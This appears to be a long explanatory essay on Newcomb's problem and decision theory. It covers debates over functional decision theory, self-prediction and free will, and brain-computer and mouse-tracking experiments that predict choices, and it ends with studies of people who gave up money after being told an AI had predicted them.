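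The founding paper gives several arguments for leaving the $1,000. Causal and evidential decision theorists would both commit to this in advance if they could, since it would raise their average from $11,000 to $990,010. The paper asks why someone who would have wanted to commit shouldn't simply act as if they had. It also points out that it seems odd for a rational person to pay to avoid free and accurate information, yet an evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold, because without one they would look into the box and then take both, as the predictor foresees.

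Another argument comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker dying in a desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy offers a ride to the city for $1,000, to be paid on arrival. Once in the city, a causal or evidential decision theorist would have nothing to gain by paying. The driver can tell this in advance and leaves them behind. *Functional Decision Theory* argues that paying the driver and leaving the $1,000 in the box are the same choice, although many people would pay the driver and still take both boxes.

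The paper suggests that moral feeling may explain the difference, since refusing to pay betrays someone who saved your life. We can remove this by supposing the driver is an unfeeling machine that requires the hitchhiker to burn the money in the street. People who would still burn it have a reason to leave the $1,000 in the box. For people who wouldn't, the original story seems to depend on gratitude and promises, so it gives little support to one-boxing.

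### The twin in the other room

This doesn't require an unusual view of causation, because the rule comes before the forecast. A causal decision theorist who evaluated rules instead of acts, and ignored what they had seen, would also take one box in both versions. Functional decision theory goes further in a problem without a predictor.

Two people who reason in exactly the same way must each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the other person's choice in place of the prediction. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other person does, but if both defect for that reason, each gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

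MacDermott and colleagues use a version in which the twins are AI agents running identical source code. There are then two ways to change an agent's decision rule. A physical intervention changes what the code does on that agent's machine and leaves the twin as it was. What they call a logical intervention means supposing that the code itself yields a different decision wherever it runs, so that the twin's choice changes too. Functional decision theory uses logical interventions.

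| Calculation | Closed box | Transparent boxes, both full | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the choice | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Intervene on the choice | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Intervene on the rule, physically | One box | One box | Defect |
| Intervene on the rule, logically | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Researchers could measure the physical effect of a rule by assigning rules to agents at random, letting a predictor study the agents, and recording what each agent wins. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody yet knows, even in principle, how to discover the effects of a logical intervention. *Functional Decision Theory* calls this "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory.

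The difficulty is that the output of a fixed function is a mathematical fact. The paper compares the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6,288 and 1,048. Both show 7,336, but neither causes the other's result. If the twins' shared function yields "cooperate", then asking what would have happened if it had yielded "defect" is like asking what would have happened if the sum had been different. The paper replies that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false. The comparison with conjectures works best while a person is still deliberating and doesn't know what they will decide, and is less helpful when they ask afterwards whether their choice mattered.

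In functional decision theory, not every correlation counts as control. If the two calculators both happen to be pink, painting one green wouldn't change the other's colour. The paper's termite problem shows which correlations count. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost them $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if either the house has no termites and the homeowner will pay, or the house has termites and the homeowner won't pay.

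An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter pays, because paying would show that the house is free of termites. Suppose the chance of termites is 1% and the predictor never makes a mistake. People whose rule is to pay receive the letter whenever they have no termites, so on average they lose $990 to the predictor and $10,000 to termites. People whose rule is to refuse lose only the $10,000. The rule affects the forecast and what the predictor does as a result, including who gets a letter, but it has no effect on the termites, so functional and causal decision theorists both refuse.

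### When two processes run the same rule

William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), doubts that there is always a fact about whether two processes run the same rule. Suppose a foreign calculator shows every result with the opposite sign from an ordinary one, so that it displays "–4" for 2 + 2. It may be computing the negative of the sum, or its makers may use the minus sign for positive numbers. The circuits are the same in either case, so whether it runs the same rule as an ordinary calculator depends on how people read the display.

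This is a serious problem for functional decision theory because a predictor is rarely an exact copy of the person. It might use a rough model, a list of past choices or a single sign. MacAskill also objects that the theory's advice must change abruptly at some point as the predictor's method gets closer to copying the person's reasoning. Under the theory, for example, the person should take both boxes if the predictor goes only by nationality, which their way of deciding doesn't affect, but only one if it runs a faithful model of their reasoning.

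Wolfgang Schwarz, who also thinks the theory is wrong, refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal. He writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he recommended major revisions and that the editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after an earlier round. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy* and still relied on the idea that several processes can implement one decision function.

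In 2026 a defender of the theory offered a "pragmatic" version that counts two processes as equivalent if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one gives those of the other. It doesn't try to say when they are really the same. The two calculators count as equivalent because adding or removing a minus sign converts between them. The person must also have good evidence that the match holds and be able to gain by acting on it. Otherwise they follow causal decision theory, so the advice changes abruptly at the point where they have a match they can use. On this version, someone should take one box if the predictor simulates their reasoning, but both if it only checks for a gene that goes with two-boxing.

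This is sensible practical guidance, but relabelling alone rules out very little. If two processes, such as a gene and a decision, have each given one answer to one question, some choice of labels will match them. The pragmatic version excludes the gene because nobody could show that it changes with the person's decision. That brings back the question of whether something would have been different if the person had decided differently, which the relabelling was supposed to avoid.

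### Leaving money on the table

The other main objection is that, under functional decision theory, the person should take the smaller amount even though they can see both boxes and know exactly what each option pays. MacAskill proposes a principle, *Guaranteed Payoffs*, that someone who is certain what every option would pay should choose the one that pays most.

In his higher-stakes example, someone must go left or right. Going right costs $100 and is always safe. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a deadly bomb on the left if it forecast that the person would go right, and nothing there if it forecast left. It has also left a note saying that it forecast right and the bomb is in place. Under functional decision theory, the person should go left. Always going left, even after reading the note, avoids the $100 charge in nearly every case and leads to death in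 one case in 10²⁴. On average, this is the better rule unless dying is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. But the person reading the note is in that one case, and going left will kill them.

The pragmatic reply compares this to ransomware. An extortionist encrypts a company's data only if it expects the company to pay, so a company that never pays will almost never be attacked. Very occasionally, an extortionist misjudges such a company and attacks, and the company loses its data because it sticks to its policy. Game theorists are used to policies that do well overall but badly in one situation. On this view, critics are judging the act in that situation while defenders are judging the policy, and both can be right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* also tries to get past the deadlock by treating the theory as one about commitments. It reports that Schwarz has called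 the theory's recommendations in such cases "insane".

Separating acts from policies shows which payoffs depend on the act and which on the policy, though it doesn't tell the person what to do. Having the best rule is worth $979,010 more on average than always taking both boxes. Once the boxes are full, though, leaving the $1,000 behind makes the person $1,000 poorer. Nobody can count on the larger gain without being willing to accept that loss. Someone who would reliably take both boxes on seeing the million never had the rule of leaving the $1,000, so the predictor would probably have left the box empty.

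The claim that choices matter through the rule therefore explains why the million is there, but it is much weaker as an account of what the person can still change. For example, someone who has always been the sort of person who wouldn't take both boxes, but does so on an impulse, leaves with $1,001,000.

### Forecasts that can't be both shown and correct

In some versions of the transparent problem, the predictor fills the second box if it forecasts that the person will take one box, without specifying what they will have seen. The contents of the box then reveal the forecast. Suppose the person always does the opposite of what was forecast. They take both boxes when the second is full and one when it is empty, so the forecast is always wrong.

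Let f(x) be what the person does when shown the forecast x. The forecast is correct only if f(x) = x. Mathematicians call such an x a *fixed point* of f, because f leaves it unchanged. With two options there are four possible ways of reacting:

| How the person reacts | Shown "one box" | Shown "both boxes" | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes one | One | One | "One box" |
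| Always takes both | Both | Both | "Both boxes" |
| Does what the forecast says | One | Both | Either |
| Does the opposite | Both | One | Neither |

The contrarian in the last row has no fixed point, so any forecast of their choice that they see will be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues note that a claim of merely statistical accuracy fails too. A predictor can't be right about 99% of such a person's choices, because it is right about none of them. In the diagram, the arrows would have to form a circle, because the choice would determine the forecast and the forecast would determine the choice.

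The contrarian is still predictable. A predictor that knew how they react could show them "one box", write "both boxes" on a card, and seal the card in an envelope. The card would be right every time. But the predictor can't tell them a correct prediction before they choose.

For the person in the third row, either forecast would come true, so the requirement of accuracy doesn't determine which one the predictor shows. If it shows "one box", the person takes one box. The predictor would have a perfect record, but it would also be deciding what the person does by showing one forecast and not the other.

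The philosopher Christopher Meacham excludes contrarians from the problem. Drescher, whose approach MacDermott and colleagues follow, has the predictor forecast what the person would do on seeing the million. A contrarian would take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the second box empty. The contrarian then sees the empty box, takes only that one, and gets nothing. The forecast was correct, although the contrarian never saw the million. MacDermott and colleagues generalise this into a principle that an accurate prediction should depend on a person's decision rule instead of on their decision.

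Another way out is for the predictor to show a probability *p* of one-boxing. If the contrarian responds by one-boxing with probability 1 − *p*, a forecast of 50% is correct. More generally, at least one forecast must be correct if the person's probability of one-boxing changes without jumps as the forecast changes. But no forecast is correct for someone who takes both boxes whenever it is 50% or higher and one box otherwise.

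People can get into the same difficulty by forecasting themselves. Gallow discusses a well-known problem in which someone must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted they would choose. If they think they will probably go to Aleppo, Death is probably there, so causal decision theory recommends Damascus. Once they expect to go to Damascus, it recommends Aleppo. It favors neither city only when they think they are equally likely to choose either. If the predicted city instead contains cake left by a fairy godmother, the theory recommends whichever city they already expect to choose.

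Functional decision theorists avoid going back and forth between the two cities. Death has probably predicted whichever city the person's rule selects, so changing the destination doesn't help them escape. Gallow agrees that causal decision theory's advice shouldn't change in this way, but thinks the theory is right about the effects of each trip. If the person meets Death in Aleppo, going to Damascus would have saved them.

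### Deciding what one already expects to do

If a forecast has a fixed point, a person can see it, believe it and then fulfil it. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, argues that this person still has something to decide. We answer "Will I go for a walk?" by looking at evidence, and "Shall I go for a walk?" by considering reasons for or against walking. Even a certain answer to the first question doesn't answer the second.

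In one of Hieronymi's examples, someone who struggles to keep up a morning walk pays neuroscientists to ensure, through a chip in the walker's brain, that the walker decides to go at 7:30. One cold morning, the walker decides to stay on the couch but remains confident that the scientists will change that decision. At 7:30 the walker thinks it over again and decides to go, and so still has to make the decision despite having been certain of it in advance.

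Hieronymi answers the objection that deciding requires regarding the future as open by arguing that it need only be open in the sense that it depends on the decision. If a genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever a person tries, the outcome is uncertain but doesn't depend on what they do. Someone who knows they will accept a job because they know they will decide to is certain of an outcome that does depend on them. It makes sense to treat an outcome as settled and plan around it when it doesn't depend on one's decisions, but not merely because it is certain.

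The million in the transparent box is certain, and the person has no control over it. Whether they will take the $1,000 may be just as certain, but it is up to them. It is less clear whether the walk is up to the person. They go only because they decide to, but if they had been about to decide against it at 7:30, the scientists would presumably have stepped in. As with the first of the two assassins, the decision causes the result, but the result might have been the same without it.

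Hieronymi thinks the real trouble comes when people predict that they will do something they have good reason not to do. Someone who expects to put off writing a review may do best to decline an invitation to write it. But they are then planning around their own future decision as if it were someone else's, which is a familiar kind of weakness of will.

Gallow reaches a similar conclusion about *foreknowledge*, meaning knowledge caused by the future events it is about. Suppose an oracle with foreknowledge tells someone choosing between $1 and $100 that they will take the $1. Gallow says they should still take the $100. If they do take the $1, they may have known they would, but that knowledge didn't make it inevitable. If they had taken the $100, the oracle would have said something else or been mistaken.

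The same distinction applies to news about outcomes. A pauper about to go into battle has a 90% chance of surviving with armour, which would cost their life savings, and a 10% chance without it. An oracle tells them that they will survive. This would make the armour a waste of money only if they were going to survive whether or not they bought it. If they buy the armour and survive, it probably saved their life, but if they survive without it, they were lucky and buying it would have been a waste. Causal decision theory therefore recommends whichever option they already think they are likely enough to choose, as it does with the cake. Gallow considers this a problem for the theory, but doesn't think foreknowledge creates it.

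For this reason, Gallow disagrees with Stern about the case where an oracle tells a smoker that their lungs will blacken. Stern thinks the smoker may as well smoke, since their lungs will blacken whatever they do. Gallow replies that the smoker knows only that their lungs will blacken. If nothing else is likely to blacken them, smoking is what makes the prophecy come true, and the smoker would have reason to doubt the oracle if they found themselves not smoking.

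An AI's forecast gives a person even less reason than an oracle's to feel that their choice is already settled. The oracle's forecast comes from the future event itself, whereas the AI's is based on what the person was like beforehand. If the AI predicts they will take the $1 and they take the $100 instead, they are $99 richer and the forecast was wrong.

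## The brain-computer duel: a machine that reacts before the movement

The predictors discussed so far have been imaginary. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2016) had people play a game against a real one, a brain-computer interface that read the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It was designed to detect that a player was about to move a foot, and to react before the foot moved.

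Ten people played. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016), a review by a team that includes some of the experiment's researchers, describes the set-up. Each player faced a button on the floor and a light on a screen. Pressing the button while the light was green won a point, and pressing it after the computer had turned the light red lost one. Players had to wait about two seconds after the light went green, but could then press whenever they liked. The average press came after 5.4 seconds, according to the biologist Jerry Coyne's post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, *New paper on “free won’t” and its relevance to “free will”* (2016).

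### What the computer read

The computer looked for the *readiness potential*, a slow negative shift in voltage over the brain's movement areas that can start more than a second before a voluntary movement. The physiologist Benjamin Libet made it famous in the 1980s by asking people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it and note when they first felt the urge. The shift began at least 300 milliseconds before the reported urge (Reimer 2022, *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?*). Libet concluded that the brain starts the movement unconsciously but the person can still veto it.

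Researchers had usually found the readiness potential by averaging dozens of recordings, lined up on the moment of movement. This method leaves out movements that people call off, because they have no such moment. Uithol and Schurger (2016), in *Reckoning the Moment of Reckoning in Spontaneous Voluntary Movement*, a commentary published with the experiment, ask where along the readiness potential the brain finally commits to moving. There might be a point after which the movement is "ballistic", meaning that it hasn't started but can no longer be stopped. The experimenters could look for that point by detecting the readiness potential live and showing a stop signal just when a movement had become likely.

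### The three stages

In the first stage the light turned red at random times. The experimenters used the brain recordings from this stage to train a classifier, a program that learned to distinguish the moments before a press from other moments. In the second and third stages the classifier ran continuously and turned the light red when it detected an upcoming press. An electrode on the calf recorded when the muscle became active, which the experimenters counted as the start of the movement. The button went down about 0.3 seconds later.

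| What happened | Random red light (stage 1) | Red light from the forecast (stages 2 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed while the light was green | About two-thirds of trials | About one-third |
| Pressed after it turned red | Very rare | About 20% |
| Began to move but stopped before pressing | Very rare | About 15% |
| Light turned red, no visible movement | About one-third | About one-third |

The forecasts halved the players' winning presses, but the computer still missed one press in three. Most of the red lights that failed to prevent a press came on after the calf muscle had become active.

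The main result was that players hardly ever moved if the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the muscle would have become active. If it turned red later, they started to move anyway, though they could often stop before their foot reached the button. The shift from one outcome to the other was gradual.

The players who kept still might not have been about to move, since the classifier could have raised a false alarm. To check, the experimenters made 40% of the trials in the later stages "silent", meaning that the computer recorded its forecast but the light stayed green until the player pressed. In these trials, many forecasts came more than 200 milliseconds before the movement. Forecasts that early were almost absent from the trials in which the light turned red and the player moved. Most likely, players who got an early red light cancelled a press they would otherwise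 have made.

The silent trials leave some doubt. Each ran until the player pressed, so a false alarm would look like an early forecast if a press happened to follow soon afterwards. The experimenters also looked for a second sign of preparation, a drop in certain brain rhythms that has a different source from the readiness potential. In trials with a red light and no movement, they found this drop in the later stages but not in the first stage, when the light came on at random. So at least some of those later trials were real cancellations, though nobody can tell which.

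### What the 200 milliseconds measure

Coyne thinks the limit is probably just reaction time. A player has to see the red light, process it and send a signal to the leg, which takes about 200 milliseconds even if the decision is still open. Measurements of stopping support him. In *Evidence for parallel activation of the pre-supplementary motor area*, volunteers pressed a key when an arrow appeared but tried to hold back if it changed colour, and they needed 210 milliseconds on average to stop. Another method gives a later limit: according to *Probing for Intentions*, Matsuhashi and Hallett interrupted people with a signal as they were about to act, and found that people could no longer stop themselves in the last 130 milliseconds or so before the action.

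There may also be a real commitment in the brain. *Simulating the point of no return in human volitional action* (2025), which models the brain areas involved on a computer, suggests that repeating an action leaves a memory trace that feeds back on itself. Once ordinary background activity sets off this feedback, it is hard to stop. The duel can't separate this from reaction time, because every cancellation was a response to a light. Someone who changes their mind unprompted doesn't need time to see a signal, so they might still be able to cancel less than 200 milliseconds before the movement.

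For the same reason, Coyne denies that the experiment supports Libet's veto, which was supposed to come from the conscious mind. Some players may not have had a conscious intention to cancel. In Libet-style experiments, people report deciding to move only about 200 to 250 milliseconds beforehand, according to *To jump or not to jump*, a study of the readiness potential in bungee jumpers. If those reports are accurate, a player shown a red light half a second before the movement hadn't yet felt an urge to press.

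Schultze-Kraft and colleagues reject Libet's idea that the veto comes from outside the brain. They compare the readiness potential to the first falling domino in a row, so a veto is like taking out a domino further along. Reimer objects that this still treats the person as standing outside their own brain and reaching in to stop it. On the usual scientific account, a brain process that would produce the movement races another, triggered by the red light, that would stop it, and both processes belong to the player.

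### A forecast of what happens if nobody intervenes

In the duel, the machine acts in advance by turning the light red, which can stop a press only because the player sees it. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from the advance action to the choice, as it did for the transparent boxes.

So the computer forecasts that the player will press soon if the light stays green. A player who sees red and keeps still doesn't prove the forecast wrong. The silent trials do test it, because the computer makes the forecast but doesn't act on it. These trials intervene on the advance action, whereas the coin toss in the kitchen intervened on the choice.

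A player who stops is also following their decision rule, which was presumably something like "press when I feel like it, unless the light is red". The computer detected the first part from the brain signal, then triggered the second by turning the light red.

Whether the player lost a point after a red light depended on whether they pressed, even when the light turned red too late for them to stop. They would have kept the point if they had kept their foot still, but by then they couldn't. The case of the final pot of coffee is the reverse, because the person can ask for tea but gets coffee anyway.

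Players also had longer to cancel the press than to cancel the start of the movement. At 100 milliseconds before the muscle became active, a player could no longer avoid moving but might still avoid pressing, and players lost a point only if they pressed.

### Braking before the driver does

The machine could have used the same forecast to press the button for the player. This would have saved some time, but the player could no longer have called off the press. Blankertz and colleagues discuss a real case of this, emergency braking. In a driving simulator, 18 people followed a car at 100 km/h, 20 metres behind it, and had to brake hard when it suddenly slowed. Their braking could be detected earlier from brain and leg-muscle signals than from the pedals. A second experiment with 20 drivers in a real car on a closed track gave similar results. The researchers estimated that a system using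 these signals could brake about 130 milliseconds sooner, which would shorten the stopping distance at 100 km/h by more than three and a half metres.

A driver who is preparing to brake may still decide that swerving is safer. *Volitional Inhibition and Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Mirabella, 2012) explains that people need to be able to cancel an action they are about to take, for example when a car appears just as they are stepping into the road. Blankertz and colleagues conclude from the duel that a machine should not trigger any critical action before the person moves, because it gains time by taking away the person's chance to reconsider.

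If the machine waited until the person could no longer stop, acting early would take nothing away from them, because the movement was coming in any case. But this point of no return probably varies from one movement to the next, and Blankertz and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell whether it has passed for a single movement.

It is safer to use the forecast for actions the machine can undo. Blankertz and colleagues mention tightening the seat belts. If the driver swerves instead of braking, the belts can loosen again, and the early forecast has done little harm. Automatic braking can only be partly undone. The system can release the brakes when the driver doesn't press the pedal, but by then the car has slowed, perhaps with a lorry close behind it.

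### Newcomb's problem with a computer mouse

In *Real-world implementation of Newcomb’s thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015) gave participants Newcomb's problem itself and recorded their mouse movements during the explanation of the task and the decision. They used these movements to predict the decision before the participant made it, with 73% accuracy. The consistency of the movements before and during the decision was also related to how long people took. The researchers interpret this as a sign of indecision between the two options.

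If the predictions were 73% accurate for both choices and the boxes held the usual sums, one-boxers would average $730,000 and two-boxers $271,000. The experiment doesn't establish this. It appeared as a one-paragraph conference abstract, which doesn't give the number of participants or how many of them took one box.

An overall accuracy of 73% shows that the movements carry information about the choice only if people made the more common choice less than 73% of the time. Someone who predicted "one box" for every reader who sent Gardner's magazine a choice, for example, would have been right 71% of the time without knowing anything about them. That predictor would have filled every box, and the two-boxers would each have left with $1,001,000.

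A larger sample also makes the estimate more precise. With 30 people, an observed accuracy of 73% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 57% to 89%. With 300, the range would be about 68% to 78%.

The abstract also doesn't say whether the prediction decided what went into the box. If the researchers derived the prediction from the recordings afterwards, they could not have acted on it before the participant chose, so the choice did not come too late to change any action based on it.

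Later research has supported the idea that movements reveal a choice. A 2025 study summarised in OBHDP's *Your computer mouse and your eye movements help predict your choices* combined cursor paths with eye tracking to predict choices such as saving or spending. Eye movements show what people are looking at, while the cursor may show which option they are considering. As in the duel, the prediction is based on signs of a decision that is already under way.

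### From one second to several months

Later work detects what an animal will choose, not only that it is about to move. At Stanford, Peixoto and colleagues built an algorithm that turns the noisy activity of groups of neurons in the movement areas of a monkey's brain into a single running measure of which option the monkey favours. They could read the decision well before the monkey moved its arm to report it. The duel's computer had an easier task because, as *Free Will and Neuroscience* points out, it predicted whether and when the player would press, not what they would do.

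A forecaster doesn't need brain signals if the same choice comes up often enough. In *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game*, laboratory mice chose left or right against a computer and got water only if both picked the same side. The computer predicted each choice from the mouse's earlier choices and rewards, then picked the opposite side. If it predicted left, it picked right. A mouse that went left as predicted got nothing, but it would have got water by going right. The water therefore depended on the mouse's choice even after the computer's move was final, unlike the million in Newcomb's problem.

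A machine predicting choices months ahead is more like the mice's opponent than like the duel's computer. The person hasn't started preparing to act, so there is no readiness potential to read, and the machine has to rely on what they have done before and on their probable future circumstances. Past choices can be informative even over short periods. Coyne puts the accuracy of brain scans that predict simple choices some seconds ahead at about 60 to 70%, and a reader of the blog points to a 2012 paper by Lages and Jaworska in which people's previous choices alone gave about 60% accuracy.

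In the usual laboratory tasks, people have no reason to move now rather than a moment later, as *Two Distinctions That Help to Chart the Interplay* observes, so they have nothing to deliberate about. The duel gave its players a reason to beat the light, but still no reason to prefer one second to another. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* reviews some recent experiments that seem to find no readiness potential before more deliberate choices.

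The bungee study probably doesn't contradict this. It found much the same readiness potential before jumps of 192 metres as before jumps of one metre. Few decisions feel weightier than jumping from 192 metres, but people standing on the platform have probably already made that decision and only have to choose when to jump. If the signal looks the same at both heights, it also reveals little about why someone jumps or what they think is at stake, which a forecaster working months ahead would need to know.

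The players' success in cancelling a press also doesn't show that people can escape a long-range forecast. A machine that detects only the preparation for a movement will miss a late change of mind. *Predict or classify*, which models how such signals arise, treats the veto as a random switch, statistically independent of the decision process before it. On that assumption, even a perfect reading of the decision process would not reveal whether a veto was coming. But a machine with records of someone booking and then cancelling the same holiday three years in a row can predict that they will cancel again.

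The players had a fraction of a second to respond, and they could do so only because the computer showed them what it had done. Someone whose choice is months away has plenty of time to object to an action taken in advance or get it reversed, if they find out about it.

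## People told that an AI has predicted them

The players in the duel could see what the computer had done, but people in Newcomb's problem know only that a predictor has forecast their choice and already acted on the forecast. Naito and Shirado (2026) put 1,305 people in this position or a similar one in four online studies, reported in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*.

In the main version, participants could take both Box A and Box B or only Box B, and they kept the money. Box A always held $1. The researchers told participants that an AI system had predicted their choice. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Their choice could not change the contents. The researchers gave no information about the AI's accuracy because they wanted to see what participants would assume.

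The arguments for taking one box or both are the same as before, but the certain money is now a third of the possible prize instead of a thousandth. If the AI is right with probability *p* whichever way people choose, the average payoffs are:

One box: $3 × *p*

Both boxes: $1 + $3 × (1 − *p*)

The two are equal when *p* is two-thirds, so someone who treats the choice as evidence should take one box only if they think the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. In Newcomb's version, the threshold was 50.05%. Someone who treats the contents as settled should take both boxes however accurate they think the AI is.

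### A robot, a wheel and a chatbot

The first study had 200 participants. Half saw a robot whose eyes followed their cursor, and learned that an AI would predict their choice. The other half saw a picker wheel that would set the contents of Box B at random. In the AI group, 41% took only Box B, compared with 26% in the wheel group.

The second study, with 601 participants, also tested whether contact with the AI made a difference. Some participants first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It asked about their last expensive purchase, and about luck and regret. Then it described their personality and said it knew what they would do next. The researchers instructed it to make people feel understood and predicted, without naming a choice. Other participants had no conversation and read only that an "AI system" had made the prediction.

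The conversation had no significant effect. Among participants who chatted, 42% took one box, compared with 45% of those who didn't. When a random generator determined the contents, 15.3% took one box, whether or not participants had first watched it make trial draws.

Naito and Shirado combined the two studies in an *odds ratio*. The odds of one-boxing are the number of people who take one box divided by the number who take both, and being told about an AI multiplied these odds by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The difference in the share of people who took one box was smaller. Across both studies, about 43% of the AI groups did, which is 2.4 times the roughly 18% of the random groups. The combined odds ratio averages two rather different results, about 2 in the first study and more than 4 in the second.

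### No AI was predicting anything

The AI in these experiments made no real predictions. In the first study, the program forecast that everyone in the AI group would take only Box B, so Box B held $3 for all 100 of them. The 41 people who took only Box B received $3, and the 59 who took both boxes received $4. One-boxers therefore earned a dollar less than two-boxers, although the main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer.

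In the kitchen diagram, this removes the arrow from the decision rule to the forecast. Neither giving up the dollar nor being the sort of person who would give it up could affect Box B. A committed two-boxer would have found the same $3. Every decision theory discussed so far would recommend taking both boxes to someone who knew all this.

The participants didn't know this, and Naito and Shirado don't call their choices irrational. Someone who wrongly believed that the AI was right 80% of the time, and who treated their choice as evidence of its prediction, would have been right to calculate from that belief an expected $2.40 from one box and $1.60 from both. The announcement affected what people earned by changing what they chose.

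Naito and Shirado calculated that one-boxing lowers earnings in the AI groups by 10.7% to 42.9%, compared with what people would earn if everyone took both boxes. In these groups, 42.9% of people gave up the dollar by taking one box. If the program always forecasts one-boxing, each of them gets $3 instead of $4, so the group earns 10.7% less (a quarter of 42.9%). If it always forecasts two-boxing, each gets nothing instead of $1, so the group earns 42.9% less.

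The mention of AI accounts for only part of this loss, because 18% of people in the random groups also gave up the dollar. By the same calculation, that would cost those groups between 4.5% and 18%. The range applies only when the forecast is the same for everyone. If a real forecaster had been right 80% of the time, the one-boxers would have earned more on average than the two-boxers.

### Job interviews, data coupons and freelance work

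In the third study, 303 people read about three imaginary situations and said what they would do, with no money at stake:

- *Job interview:* A company has finished interviewing a candidate. It has decided to make an offer only if it predicts that the candidate won't interview elsewhere. An equally attractive company now invites the candidate to an interview.
- *Data coupon:* A phone company has reserved a discounted plan for customers it predicts will use little data. A customer who doesn't yet know which plan they have can claim a free coupon for extra data.
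- *Freelance work:* A platform has given priority for a well-paid task to people it predicts will apply for that task alone. A freelancer can also apply for a badly paid task, which they are certain to get.

Turning down the interview, the coupon or the badly paid task corresponds to leaving the dollar in Box A. Each participant read one story with an AI forecast, one with a forecast by human experts and one with no forecast. They turned down the extra option in 10.6% of cases without a forecast, 26.7% with an AI forecast and 36.6% with a forecast by human experts.

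The effect also occurred with human experts, and was somewhat stronger than with AI. The first two studies could not have shown this because they compared AI only with chance. Naito and Shirado suggest that people often organise their behaviour around what others expect of them, and that AI is a new source of such expectations.

The stories are less tightly controlled than the boxes. In the coupon story, the company predicts whether the customer is a light user, not whether they will claim the coupon. Refusing the coupon is therefore at most a sign of being a light user, just as an academic career was a sign of the gene in Nozick's example. Customers also already have a fair idea of how much data they use. In the interview story, the company's decision is final, but some readers may have doubted this because of their experience with real employers, or felt that going to another interview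 would be disloyal. The size of the effect varied from story to story.

### Five rounds with a forecast that never changed

In the fourth study, 201 people made the choice with the boxes five times. After each round, they learned what the AI had predicted and what they had won. The program predicted one-boxing in every round for 100 of them and two-boxing in every round for the other 101, but the participants didn't know the predictions were fixed.

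The program did not learn, but its forecasts became more accurate for the people it always predicted would take both boxes. Its accuracy for this group, which equaled the share who took both, rose from 48.5% to 69.3%. Anyone in the group who took one box found it empty and earned nothing that round, and many then switched to taking both.

Naito and Shirado describe this as self-fulfilling. But people who were only learning from their winnings would have behaved the same way, so the rise doesn't show that anyone was conforming to a prediction.

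When the program always forecast one-boxing, the share of people who took one box hardly changed. Each person in this group saw results that seemed to justify what they were doing. One-boxers won $3 every time and saw forecasts that were always right, while two-boxers won $4 every time and saw forecasts that were always wrong. They would have had to try both options to find out that the forecast didn't depend on their choice.

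In the last round, 30.6% of the people who were always forecast to take both boxes still took one box, even though the forecast had been wrong every time they did. Those who kept one-boxing still rated the AI as more accurate than chance. Naito and Shirado point out that 30.6% is twice the 15.3% who took one box with the random generator in the second study.

That comparison has two weaknesses. Nobody played five rounds with a random generator, so we don't know how many people would have one-boxed in that case. Also, participants in the fourth study received their average winnings over the five rounds, so leaving Box A behind once cost them 20 cents instead of a dollar. Some may have been willing to pay that to see whether the forecast would change.

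### Why people gave up the dollar

Naito and Shirado's explanation, which they call *predictive binding*, combines the belief that the AI's forecast will match what a person expects to do with the belief that the person will actually do it. Someone who holds both beliefs sees only two possible results, taking one box with $3 in it or two boxes with $1 between them, and prefers the $3. Gardner's correspondents who planned to settle on one box and then switch at the last minute held the first belief but not the second.

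The account fits Hieronymi's distinction between asking "Will I?" and "Shall I?". Naito and Shirado suggest that when people think a predictor already knows what they will do, their answer to "Will I?" starts to work like an intention, and they carry it out instead of comparing the payoffs again.

There is good evidence that belief in the AI's accuracy isn't enough to explain the choice. In the second study, after choosing but before seeing what was in Box B, participants estimated how often the predictor would match their choice in 100 plays. The average estimate was about 62% in the AI groups and about 50% in the random groups, so mentioning AI made people think they were predictable. But within the AI groups, one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. If belief in accuracy alone had driven the choice, the one-boxers' estimates should have been clearly higher.

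An accuracy of 62% is also below the 66.7% above which one-boxing has the higher expected payoff. Someone who believed the prediction was 62% accurate, and treated their choice as evidence of what had been predicted, would have expected $1.86 from taking one box and $2.14 from taking both. Individual estimates varied, so on this calculation one-boxing would have made sense for some participants, but not for the average one.

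The estimates are limited because participants gave them only for the option they had chosen. A one-boxer who thought the AI predicts one-boxing for nearly everybody would give it a high score without believing that their own choice was any sign of its prediction. To calculate the payoffs, a person also needs to know how often the AI would be right if they took both boxes.

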